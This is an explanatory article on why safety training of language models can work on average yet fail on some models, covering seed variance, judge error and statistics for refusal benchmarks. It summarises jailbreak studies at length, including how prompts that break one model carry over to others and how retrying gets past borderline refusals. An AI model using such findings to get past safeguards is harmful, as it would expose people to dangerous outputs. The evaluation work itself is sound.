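# Why a safety technique that works on average can fail on some models

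## What can an average effect over many models hide?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of text to predict what comes next. Predicting text well does not make a model safe to release, so developers train it further, for instance to refuse to help build a weapon. Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, has produced many methods for this further training. A paper that proposes one usually reports a single figure for how much the method lowered the rate of harmful answers, either on one model or on average over a handful. Even if the figure is correct, a developer who relies on it can be misled, because the method may do nothing or do harm on a different model.

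### Training terms

Pretraining, the first stage of training, repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its prediction error. The resulting model is called the base model. Lambert (2025) gives an example of a base model's behavior in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies the right name, then continues with text about governors, gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences.

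That further training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict the rankings, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. Unlearning, as *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) defines it, removes or suppresses unwanted knowledge, such as how to synthesize a dangerous chemical.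 An intervention is any change of this sort intended to alter a model's safety.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. A model family, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, is a group of models from one developer that share an architecture and much of their training. A seed is the number that sets the random choices in a training run. The pretraining seed sets the initial weights and the order of the data, and the post-training seed sets the random choices in fine-tuning or preference training on a given base model.

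Researchers vary the post-training seed far more often than the pretraining seed, for the obvious reason that pretraining takes much more computation. Pretraining OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3,640 units of computation, while post-training InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, took 4.9 units for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*).

### Ten models and one average

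The effect of an intervention on a model is the change in a safety score between the model with the intervention and the same model without it. Let the score be the percentage of test prompts that draw a harmful answer. Then the effect on model *i* is

effect*ᵢ* = (harmful answers with the intervention) − (harmful answers without it)

and a negative number is an improvement. The average effect is the mean of these numbers over all the models tested.

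Suppose a team tests a technique on ten models, and harmful answers fall by 10 percentage points in nine of them but rise by 40 in the tenth. The average effect is (9 × (−10) + 40) / 10 = −5, so the paper reports a 5-point improvement. But nine models improved by twice that much, and the tenth may have gone from 10% harmful answers to 50%. The median would be worse in one respect, because it is −10 and gives no hint of the tenth model. Testing with more prompts wouldn't help either, because the average is already accurate.

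The tenth model is also hard to interpret. It could be at the far end of a wide spread, belong to a second cluster of models on which the intervention fails, or be the only model of some identifiable kind in the sample. The table gives a cleaner example of each case, again with ten models and an average effect of −5.

| Case | Effects on the ten models, in points | Average effect | Models made worse |
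|---|---|---|---|
| Wide spread | −25, −20, −15, −10, −5, −5, 0, +5, +10, +15 | −5 | 3 |
| Two clusters, no known trait separates them | −20 in five models, +10 in five | −5 | 5 |
| Failing group with a known trait | −20 in seven models of family A, +30 in three of family B | −5 | 3 |

When a technique's effect varies widely between models, we can't tell in advance which models it will fail on. It therefore makes sense to test every model after applying the technique and before release, and to publish the average effect with a prediction interval, the range in which the next model's effect should fall.

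When a technique works on one cluster of models and fails on another, the average effect falls in the gap between them, where there are no models. It is more useful to report the share of training runs that fail and the mean effect among those that succeed. If the post-training seed determines which cluster a model lands in, a developer can repeat post-training with a new seed and keep a successful run. If the pretraining run determines it, repeating the fine-tuning won't help, and the developer needs a different base model or a different intervention.

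Clusters of this kind occur even among models with identical training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) randomized the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, using 80 different seeds. They then continued pretraining each copy on the same mix of text, a tenth of it from the multiple-choice test MMLU. One cluster of runs ended near 0% accuracy because those models never learned the answer format. The other ended at or above 25%, the score of random guessing. With the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, the failing cluster disappeared. The split also appeared in a continuous measure of prediction error, so it was not an artefact of scoring answers as right or wrong. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) follows ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small research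 models, and links jumps in capability to the moment in training when a model learns certain attention patterns. If that is right, two checkpoints of a single run could fall in different clusters. Both papers measured capabilities rather than safety, so they establish only that such clusters are possible.

### When a known trait marks the failures

A failing group is a set of models that share some trait and on which the intervention does nothing or does harm. The remedy is to check models for the trait before training and not use the intervention on those that have it. Retraining with a new seed wouldn't help. Neither would publishing a wider range, which would make the method look erratic when it is predictable.

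Model family can be such a trait. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, reports that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 by 21.4 points, even though random rewards should teach a model nothing. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse with random rewards, so an average over the three families would not accurately describe any of them. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) replicates the gain in Qwen and finds that the same kind of training makes an OLMo model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, collapse.

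The model family may not be the cause of the gain, though. *Checking the Checkers* lists three competing explanations, including that Qwen had already seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. If that explanation is right, the gain depends on exposure to the test, and being a Qwen model is only a proxy for that exposure. A developer who sorted models by family would then misjudge a Llama model that had seen the same problems. The review also cites gains on models outside the Qwen family and treats the question as open.

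In a well-known case from medicine, the trait and the mechanism do coincide. *Gefitinib or carboplatin-paclitaxel in pulmonary adenocarcinoma* (2009) reports a trial that assigned 1,217 lung cancer patients in East Asia to either gefitinib or standard chemotherapy. Gefitinib did better overall, with a hazard ratio of 0.74, meaning that the disease progressed or the patient died at about three quarters of the rate under chemotherapy. Among the 261 patients whose tumours had a mutation in a gene called EGFR, the hazard ratio was 0.48. Among the 176 who tested negative, it was 2.85. Gefitinib was much worse for these patients, and a doctor who relied on the overall result would have given them the wrong drug. According to *Epidermal Growth Factor Receptor Tyrosine Kinase Inhibitors for Elderly Patients*, tumours responded in 1.1% of the mutation-negative patients on gefitinib and in 23.5% of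 those on chemotherapy.

A treatment can have a positive average effect in a subgroup and still harm some of its members. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) shows that the data can imply that the treatment harms many individuals in such a subgroup.

### What a model allows and a patient does not

The gefitinib trial could compare groups. It could not say of any single patient whether that person would have done better on the other drug, because nobody saw the same patient take each drug under the same conditions. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference and works out what it costs. Take an outcome that is either good or bad. The fraction negatively affected is the share of people who would have a good outcome without the treatment and a bad one with it. An experiment, however large, generally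 cannot pin this share down, and can only place it between two bounds. Where nothing else is known about the individuals, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the shares with a good outcome without and with the treatment, the bounds are

max(0, *p*₀ − *p*₁) ≤ fraction negatively affected ≤ min(*p*₀, 1 − *p*₁)

Suppose half the patients in a trial recover untreated and 60% recover with the drug, an average gain of 10 percentage points. The drug could harm no one, or it could harm as many as 40% of patients, who would have recovered without it, while rescuing another 50%. The trial data would look the same in both cases. Kallus concludes that an average effect of zero is not enough to call a change harmless.

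Doctors can partly get around this with repeated crossover trials, in which each patient takes several treatments in turn and some of them more than once. *Heterogeneity in blood pressure response to 4 antihypertensive drugs* describes a Swedish trial with 280 participants, four drugs and treatment periods of about eight weeks. Individual responses differed enough that matching each person to the best drug could have lowered systolic pressure by a further 4.4 mm Hg on average. The design paper, *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study*, explains that without repeated treatments, the investigators could not have distinguished a patient's better response to one drug from the effects of the season or ordinary day-to-day variation. Such trials remain rare because, according to *Response heterogeneity*, they are long, expensive and sometimes unethical, and they depend on one treatment wearing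 off fully before the next begins.

A researcher who works on language models doesn't have these problems, because the weights are a file that can be copied. The researcher can apply the intervention to one copy, leave the other alone, and give both the same prompts. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about survey respondents simulated with a language model, whom an experimenter can always observe under any treatment. A researcher can therefore count the share of models that safety training harms, which Kallus could only bound. In the ten-model example, that share is one in ten. A paper that has tested ten models with and without its intervention could report this share without further experiments.

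### One base model, many possible effects

The count needs a qualification, because training is random. Copying the weights gives the untreated model exactly, but fine-tuning the copy gives only one of the many treated models that different post-training seeds would have produced. Three runs on one base model might show effects of −15, −10 and +10. Their mean is −5, and a team that had done only the third run would have filed this base model under "harmed". So each base model has a distribution of effects, and a single run is one draw from it. (Some of the variation between runs is only measurement noise, and separating the two takes repeated measurement.)

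If fine-tuning does harm in 10% of runs across ten base models, it could carry a one-in-ten risk on every model, or it could always do harm on one model and never on the other nine. In the first case, a developer who gets a bad result can train again with a new seed and will probably be fine. In the second, retraining the affected model will never help. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from one run per model, however many models they test.

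The common practice of releasing the best of several training runs also biases the evidence about a method. Lambert advises teams to run several seeds on their best few settings, since the seed can affect the final model, and notes that a team training a model for release can benefit from a lucky outlier. This is good advice for building a product, but the released model is then likely to be better than a typical run, and someone who repeats the recipe once should expect a somewhat worse model.

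### Equal scores, different failures

So far each model has had a single score, which is itself an average over prompts. Two models that each give harmful answers to 20 out of 100 prompts have the same score even if they fail on entirely different prompts. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives an example of one model fine-tuned with two different seeds. Both versions are 60% accurate, but their predictions overlap on only 20% of the test items, the smallest overlap possible at that accuracy.

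The best evidence on safety comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a prompt that words a harmful request so as to get past a model's refusals. The team gave the same safety training to 75 base models of one billion parameters each, using two post-training seeds, and sampled 20 answers from every resulting model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For each pair of models, they correlated the rates at which each prompt got past refusal, correcting for the noise that comes from sampling answers at random. This correlation measures how far the same prompts tend to work on both models, regardless of how often each model fails overall. It averaged 0.984 between models built on the same base model. It fell to 0.811 between models from different pretraining runs on the same data, and only slightly further,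 to 0.779, when the data also differed.

A correlation of 0.811 is high, partly because nearly all the models refuse the plainest requests and comply with the strongest jailbreaks, but the models still disagree enough to matter in practice. A prompt that got past one model at least nine times in ten did the same to another model built on the same base model 75.0% of the time, and to a model from another pretraining run on the same data 60.9% of the time. A developer who trains against the prompts that break one checkpoint has therefore covered a good part of the next pretraining run's weaknesses, but not all of them. Equal safety scores for the two models would not reveal the rest.

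## How can a difference between models be told from measurement noise?

Suppose a team gives one base model the same safety training twice, with a different post-training seed each time, and tests both resulting models on a refusal benchmark of 400 harmful prompts. The first model gives a harmful answer to 80 prompts (20%) and the second to 100 (25%). The 5-point gap may come from the seed, the choice of prompts, randomness in how the models generate answers, or mistakes by the judge (the model or rule that labels each answer as harmful or as a refusal).

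To measure how much any one step contributes, the team has to repeat that step and hold the others fixed.

| Source of variation | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Score the same model on a new set of prompts of the same kind |
| Sampling of answers | Draw several answers to each prompt from the same weights |
| Judge | Label the same answers with other judges, and some of them by hand |
| Post-training seed | Repeat the post-training on the same base model |
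| Pretraining run | Pretrain again on the same data, then apply the same post-training |
| Model family | Apply the same intervention to base models from several developers |

The table lists repetitions roughly in order of the resources they need, from least to most. Repetitions that need more resources also include the kinds of noise found in those that need less. For example, a new pretraining run also involves newly sampled answers, so the team has to measure the sampling noise separately and subtract it.

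Reusing a pretraining seed doesn't reproduce the run. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their base models twice more from its original seed and gave the results the same safety training. The two new runs differed from each other only through small irregularities in how GPUs do arithmetic, yet the prompt-by-prompt correlation between models from these same-seed runs was 0.844, only a little above the 0.81 for models from different seeds.

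### Testing the 5-point gap

If a model gives harmful answers at a long-run rate *p*, its score on *n* prompts has a standard error (the typical distance between the score and *p*) of

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The binomial standard error is √(0.20 × 0.80 / 400) = 0.020, or 2.0 points, for the first model and 2.2 points for the second. If the two models had answered separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the gap would be √(2.0² + 2.2²) ≈ 2.9 points. The gap would then be 1.7 standard errors, below the conventional threshold of 1.96, so the team couldn't rule out chance.

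But both models answered the same 400 prompts, and the team can use this. Say that 70 prompts drew a harmful answer from both models, 10 from the first only and 30 from the second only. The 360 prompts on which the models agree contribute nothing to the gap. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 30, the standard error of the gap is

√(*b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)² / *n*) / *n* = √39 / 400 ≈ 0.016

The gap is now 3.2 standard errors, so the two models very probably differ, at least by this judge's labels. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, made such paired comparisons for more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired gap is usually close to the binomial noise of one model. For 400 prompts and a score near 20%, a gap therefore needs to be about 4 points to deserve attention. Wang's data come from tests of correctness, such as mathematics and programming,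 so this rule of thumb may fit refusals less well.

Binomial noise combines the luck of which prompts are in the benchmark with the luck of which answers the model happened to write. If prompt *i* draws a harmful answer with probability *pᵢ*, then

*p*(1 − *p*) = variance of *pᵢ* across prompts + average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)

Suppose the first model always refuses 290 of the prompts, always complies with 50 and complies half the time with the other 60. The equation becomes 0.16 = 0.1225 + 0.0375. Dividing each term on the right by 400 and taking the square root gives 1.75 points of noise from the choice of prompts and 0.97 points from sampling answers. Ten answers per prompt would cut the noise from sampling answers to 0.31 points but wouldn't change the noise from the choice of prompts. A team that runs its benchmark five times and reports the spread therefore measures only the noise from sampling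 answers, which is the smaller of the two in this example.

Whether the larger part matters depends on what the team wants to know. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on similar questions in general, which needs wider error bars. A developer worried about misuse wants to know the general accuracy, since attackers won't restrict themselves to the benchmark. Prompts that resemble each other also provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a corrected standard error for clustered questions.

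### Refusals that flip

The 60 borderline prompts are invented, but real models also have borderline prompts. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful requests and sampled 20 answers to each, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. (Temperature sets how randomly a model picks the next word. At zero it always picks the most likely one.) A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 answers. At temperature 1.0 alone the range was 12% to 24%, and even at zero, where answers should in principle be identical, it was 5% to 12%.

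Some of the flipping reflects disagreement about what counts as partial compliance. When Larsen merged that label with refusal, the average share of prompts that flipped fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. When he merged it with full compliance, the share fell to 17.8%. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while requests about self-harm hardly flipped.

Larsen concludes that evaluators who use different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. This is right for a single prompt. At temperature 1.0, one answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of five answers 90.3% of the time. The risk is much smaller for the overall score, because most of the changes between samples cancel out. Even if a quarter of the 876 prompts had an equal chance of drawing a refusal or a harmful answer, the sampling noise in the score would be √(0.25 × 0.25 / 876), or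 0.8 percentage points. The changes matter more to someone who wants to know which prompts break a model, and to an attacker who can ask again. Among prompts that drew full compliance at least once, the median number of attempts needed would be about two.

### Errors that follow the model

Scoring more answers does not remove the error that comes from the judge model. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models label 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Rewording the judges' instructions accounted for under 0.5% by itself, but it also shifted different judges' scores in different directions, which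 added 12.4%. Conventional standard errors omit all of these sources, and in Messing's safety and political-ideology examples they were 53% to 70% too small. The problem is worse in larger benchmarks, because adding prompts shrinks the reported error without reducing the error from the judge.

A judge that is equally strict with every model has little effect on a comparison between models, because most of the bias cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. But a judge whose errors depend on the model can create a false difference. Suppose that two models both comply with 20% of prompts, and that the judge catches every harmful answer but also wrongly flags 2% of the first model's refusals and 8% of the second's. The scores will be 21.6% and 26.4%. The judge's errors account for the entire 4.8-point gap, yet it would be statistically significant in the paired test.

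*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges with human labels on 6,642 answers from attacks on four models. The judges' accuracy varied with both the model and the attack, and on average it was only slightly better than chance. That average understates their accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the many easy refusals. Larsen found a smaller difference between models on prompts where all five answers at temperature zero were identical. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the identical answers inconsistently on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and on 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Fine-tuning can add to the risk by making a model's answers incoherent, which some judges misread. Labelling some answers from each model by hand is a practical check, because a judge's agreement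 with people on one model's answers is weak evidence that it will agree with them on another's.

### Splitting variance between starting models and runs

The paired test can show that two particular models differ. To learn how much an intervention's effect varies in general, a team has to apply it several times to each of several starting models. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) work out the statistics for unlearning in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, and the same argument holds for any intervention.

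Take *I* starting models with *J* runs on each, and let *Zᵢⱼ* be the effect in run *j* on model *i*. Let *mᵢ* be the average effect that model *i* would show over endlessly many runs, and *μ* the average of *mᵢ* over all possible starting models. Then

*Zᵢⱼ* − *μ* = (*mᵢ* − *μ*) + (*Zᵢⱼ* − *mᵢ*)

The first bracket is the difference between this starting model and the average one. The second is the difference between this run and the average run on the same model. The second bracket averages zero for every starting model, so the two are uncorrelated and their variances add:

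σ²(total) = σ²(between) + σ²(within)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share that comes from the starting models:

ICC = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within))

An ICC of 0 means that knowing the starting model doesn't help predict the effect, and an ICC of 1 means that every run on a given model has the same effect. The ICCs of the unlearning methods that Lanyon and colleagues tested cover nearly this whole range.

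Now average all the results. The *J* runs on one model share the same *mᵢ*, so averaging them divides only the within part by *J*. Averaging over *I* independent starting models then divides everything by *I*:

variance of the average effect = (σ²(between) + σ²(within) / *J*) / *I*

With a single starting model, *I* = 1, and however large *J* becomes, σ²(between) remains in full. For example, let the standard deviation be 6 points between starting models and 3 points within them, so that the ICC is 36/45 = 0.8. Ten runs on one starting model give an average with a standard error of √(36 + 0.9) ≈ 6.1 points. A thousand runs would bring it down to 6.0. One run on each of ten starting models gives √(45/10) ≈ 2.1 points. The team with ten runs on one model also can't see its own error, because the spread among its runs suggests a standard error of 3/√10 ≈ 0.9 points. (How to divide a fixed budget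 between the two kinds of repetition depends on their costs as well.)

Chang and colleagues studied base models from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs on each. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often jailbreaks worked, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. For models that share a dataset, this gives an ICC of 32/(32 + 19), or about 0.63. That estimate is quite uncertain, since the interval for the pretraining run's share is 16% to 59%. Estimating a dataset's average from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 points. Using three base models with one post-training seed each reduced it to 1.99, which matches the formula.

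Measurement noise can add to either part of the split. Independent sampling noise in each treated model's score adds to the within part and makes the measured ICC too low. Noise in the untreated model's score adds to the between part and makes the measured ICC too high. This happens because the team subtracts the same untreated score from all *J* results on a starting model, so an error in that score shifts them all together and looks like a real difference between starting models. Drawing more answers from the untreated models than from the treated ones is therefore worthwhile. A judge that consistently misreads one model's style also adds to the between part.

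### Comparing two models prompt by prompt

The variance split deals with how often models fail. Sampling noise also affects comparisons of which prompts they fail on, because it lowers the observed correlation between two models' success rates on average. With only 20 answers per prompt, as in Chang and colleagues' experiment, even two copies of one model would get somewhat different success rates and correlate at less than 1. The noise widens the spread of each model's rates, but it can't make the two sets of rates move together, because the draws are independent.

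Charles Spearman published the standard correction in 1904. It divides the observed correlation by the geometric mean of the two models' reliabilities:

corrected *r* = observed *r* / √(*ρ*ₐ*ρ*ᵦ)

A model's reliability, *ρ*, is the expected correlation between its measured rates and those from a second measurement of the same model with the same number of answers per prompt. Chang and colleagues estimated it by splitting the 20 answers to each prompt into two sets of ten and correlating the rates from the two sets. That correlation, *h*, is the reliability of a measurement with ten answers per prompt. The Spearman–Brown formula, *ρ* = 2*h*/(1 + *h*), uses it to estimate the reliability with all 20.

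If *h* is 0.80 for both models, each has a reliability of 1.6/1.8 ≈ 0.89. Two copies of the same model would correlate at 0.89, so an observed correlation of 0.72 between different models is corrected to 0.72/0.89 ≈ 0.81. Without this correction, a reader would mistake disagreement caused by the short measurement for a difference between the models.

The correction removes only noise that changes from one answer to the next. If a judge makes the same mistake every time, the correction treats the mistake as reliable signal, and two models that write nearly identical answers will seem to agree more than they do. To check for this, two members of Chang's team labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. Before any noise correction, correlations were higher between models that shared a base model than between models from different pretraining runs, by 0.156 on the human labels and 0.203 on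 the judge's. The judge therefore didn't create the difference, though it may have exaggerated it.

### The best and worst of several runs

Noise alone can make the worst of several results look bad, and that is the result people check first when looking for models on which a technique fails. Among ten draws from a normal distribution, the highest is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the lowest 1.5 below. If a team scored ten identical copies of the first model on the 400 prompts, where sampling noise has a standard deviation of 0.97 points, it should expect the best and worst scores to differ by about 3 points.

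In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), safety training of Qwen3-8B with two seeds produced results that differed by at most 2.3 points in the rate of harmful answers and 8.0 points in over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) on the XSTest test. Each figure is the largest of about 35 comparisons across three training recipes and 12 passes through the data, so a typical difference must be smaller.

Picking the extreme case on one set of data and measuring it on another reduces the effect of luck on the result. Chang and colleagues did this for prompts. They used half of a model's answers to find the 10% of prompts that broke it most often, then used the other half to measure how often those prompts succeeded.

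### Is variation between seeds harmless?

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, applied the same check to whole training runs and concluded that most differences between seeds are measurement noise. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled pictures, changing only the seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best runs exceeded 95%. He then split the test pictures into two halves. The quarter of runs that scored highest on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points above average on the second.

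His explanation is that each picture has its own probability of fooling a trained network, and that a run's mistake on one picture says almost nothing about its mistakes on others. Some runs then make fewer mistakes on a given test set by luck, although all are equally good on new pictures. To estimate the real variation between runs, Jordan subtracts what independent mistakes would produce:

real variance = *n*/(*n* − 1) × (variance of the test score − (1/*n*²) × sum of the variances on each picture)

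The test score had a standard deviation of 0.149 points between runs, and independent mistakes alone would produce 0.145. The real differences between runs had a standard deviation of 0.033 points. If safety training varied this little, one run per method would be enough, and releasing the best of several seeds, as Lambert suggests, would gain nothing.

Jordan found exceptions, however, and they resemble safety work. One was unstable fine-tuning. When he fine-tuned BERT-Large, an early language model, 1,000 times to recognize paraphrases, the real standard deviation was 2.08 points, against 0.21 for the smaller BERT-Base. Another was test data unlike the training data. Classifiers trained on photographs varied by 0.034 points on new photographs and by 0.257 on sketches. Safety training is a kind of fine-tuning, and people write jailbreaks to look unlike the requests a model learned to refuse.

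Two later studies of language models, neither of which measured safety, had mixed results. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. Significant differences were more common than chance would produce on one question-answering benchmark, but less common than chance would produce on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), scores from repeated fine-tuning runs varied about twice as much as the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of 1,000 test questions.

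Chang and colleagues did, and their numbers allow a rough test of Jordan's explanation. A rate between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so if models failed independently on each of the 3,212 jailbreak prompts, the standard deviation of the average between runs would be at most √(0.25/3,212), or 0.9 points. The standard error they report for a single model is 3.44 points. Some models must therefore fail more often than others across many prompts at once, so the differences between them aren't "harmless test-set noise" in Jordan's sense.

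How far that weakness extends is less certain. Many of the prompts reuse one of 91 jailbreak templates, and a model that fails on one prompt built from a template will tend to fail on the others. Part of the 3.44 points could therefore be due to which templates the benchmark happens to include. Jordan's split would help settle this by ranking the models on half of the templates and checking whether the ranking holds on the other half.

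## Does the same safety training work equally on every pretraining run?

The same safety training works about equally well on different pretraining runs when measured by how often jailbreaks succeed, give or take a few percentage points. But a jailbreak that works well on one run often works less well on another. Chang and colleagues found both results. As far as they know, they were the first to repeat whole pretraining runs and then train every resulting model to refuse.

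### Earlier work on repeated pretraining

The experiment builds on *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). That paper defines a training procedure as underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently in new conditions. A developer then can't determine from a good test score which of these models they have.

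Most papers on BERT had used one publicly released checkpoint, so their conclusions held for that checkpoint but not necessarily for the training procedure that produced it. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times with different seeds. They recommended testing an intervention by applying it to every run and comparing each treated model with the same run untreated. Their statistical method repeatedly resamples both the runs and the test examples, so the error bars reflect random variation in both.

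*PolyPythias* (2025) extended the Pythia family to ten seeds at each of five sizes and found language modelling largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Neither suite included a model trained to refuse.

The base models for the safety experiment came from *DataDecide* (2025), a project on whether small experiments can predict which pretraining data will work best at a larger scale. It covers 25 datasets and 14 model sizes, up to one billion parameters. At the largest size, it includes three complete runs on each dataset that differ only in their pretraining seed.

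### Which jailbreaks work

Chang and colleagues post-trained each of these 75 base models with two seeds, which gave them 150 models to compare. They followed a published recipe from Tülu 3, with supervised fine-tuning on about 866,000 examples, 13% of them safety data, and then DPO. The post-training seed changed only the order of the examples. A judge model, WildGuard, labelled whether each answer to the 3,212 jailbreak prompts was a refusal.

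The table sets the noise-corrected correlations given earlier beside two further measures of how far pairs of models agree.

| What the two models share | Number of pairs | Correlation | Carry-over of the most effective prompts | Leads of 10 to 20 points that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 75 | 0.984 | 0.994 | 2.2% |
| Dataset, but not the pretraining run | 300 | 0.811 | 0.931 | 25.3% |
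| Neither | 10,800 | 0.779 | 0.919 | 26.6% |

The carry-over column covers the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model, and shows their success rate on the other model divided by their success rate on the first. The last column covers attack templates, which are reusable wordings that can carry many different requests. For pairs of templates where one beats the other by 10 to 20 points on the first model, it shows how often the order reverses on the second.

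A new pretraining run accounts for most of the change in every measure in the table, and a new dataset adds little. The correlations fell in the same order for all 25 datasets. This surprised the team, who had predicted that the dataset would matter at least as much as the run.

The dataset's small role needs some qualification, because many of the 25 datasets are variants of one another. They come from five groups of sources, and two datasets may contain the same web text filtered differently. The most unusual dataset keeps only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated highest for educational quality. Models trained on it correlated at 0.794 with each other across runs, but at only 0.647 with models trained on the other datasets. So an unusual enough dataset can matter nearly as much as a new run.

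The correlation of 0.811 also overstates how much two runs share particular weaknesses, since part of it comes from prompts that work or fail on nearly every model. For 1,212 of the prompts, the team could estimate how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, and subtract both. The remainder reflected how each model responded to a particular combination of template and request. On this measure, models with the same base model correlated at 0.946, and models from different runs on the same dataset at 0.421.

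These weaknesses are specific enough to identify a run. Using the success rates of all the prompts on one model, the team always picked out the other model with the same base model from 75 candidates. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, they were right 98% of the time. They also tried to identify the dataset of a held-out run, and were right in 24 of 50 cases.

Still, most differences between runs are a matter of degree. Only about 0.2% of prompts succeeded at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% of the time on a model from another run on the same dataset.

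The post-training seed had only a small effect, unlike the fine-tuning seed in earlier work on BERT. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021), which used ten pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning runs on each, found that a new fine-tuning seed changed individual predictions more than a new pretraining seed did. A likely reason for the difference is that fine-tuning BERT for a task normally adds an output layer with random starting weights. The safety training added no new weights, so its seed had less to change.

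### How often jailbreaks work

The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in models' overall failure rates, compared with 32% for the base model and 19% for the post-training seed. This is consistent with the correlations because a correlation ignores averages. An invented example with four prompts shows how two models' failures can be highly correlated even when their overall failure rates differ.

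| Model | Success rate of each prompt | Average | Correlation with model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | 50% | 1 |
| B | 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% | 40% | 1 |
| C | 40%, 20%, 80%, 60% | 50% | 0.6 |

Model B is safer than A, but the same prompts work best on both. Model C is as safe as A on average, but has different weak points. In the experiment, changing the dataset mostly affected how safe the model was overall, while changing the pretraining run substantially affected where its weak points were.

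The sizes of the differences also help explain the result. The standard deviation of the overall rate was 3.5 percentage points between datasets, 2.7 between base models on one dataset and 2.1 between post-training seeds. Within a single model, the standard deviation of success rates across prompts was about 35 points. Two runs can therefore differ substantially on individual prompts while the differences nearly cancel in the average.

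After correcting for the judge's errors, the 150 models failed on between 21% and 36% of attempts. No model or group of models stands out as one on which the training failed. However, these rates were measured after safety training, so they don't measure how much the training changed each model. If the base models already differed in how readily they complied, some of the spread existed before safety training.

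The 49% share for the dataset depends heavily on the judge. When the team used a second judge model, Qwen3Guard, the split became 23% for the dataset, 49% for the base model and 28% for the post-training seed. For harmless requests, measured by how often a model answers, the base model's share was 72%. The base model's share ranged from 24% to 72% across all the combinations of labels and prompts for which the team reports a split. Outside harmless requests, the team doesn't claim to know whether the dataset or the base model matters more.

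WildGuard also labelled far too many answers as compliant. The models failed on 52.8% of attempts according to its labels. Two authors labelled a sample of answers from the 150 models by hand, without seeing WildGuard's labels, and agreed with only 53% of its compliance labels. WildGuard missed very few answers that they considered compliant. Correcting for these errors lowers the average failure rate to 27.8% (interval 23.0% to 32.4%).

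The correction hardly affects the correlations, because multiplying all of a model's rates by the same factor leaves its correlations unchanged. The gap in correlation between sharing a base model and sharing only a dataset fell from 0.173 to 0.168. But the correction assumes that the judge is equally inaccurate on every model, and the team had little chance of noticing a difference between models with only about 16 labelled answers per dataset.

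The 1,200 hand labels mentioned earlier, which cover four other models, give some reason for concern. By those labels, the two models built on one base model failed about 28% of the time and the two built on another about 33%. By the judge's labels, the figures were 47% and 48%. With only 100 prompts, the 5-point difference in the hand labels could be chance, but if it is real, it was obscured in the judge's labels, which show a difference of only 1 point.

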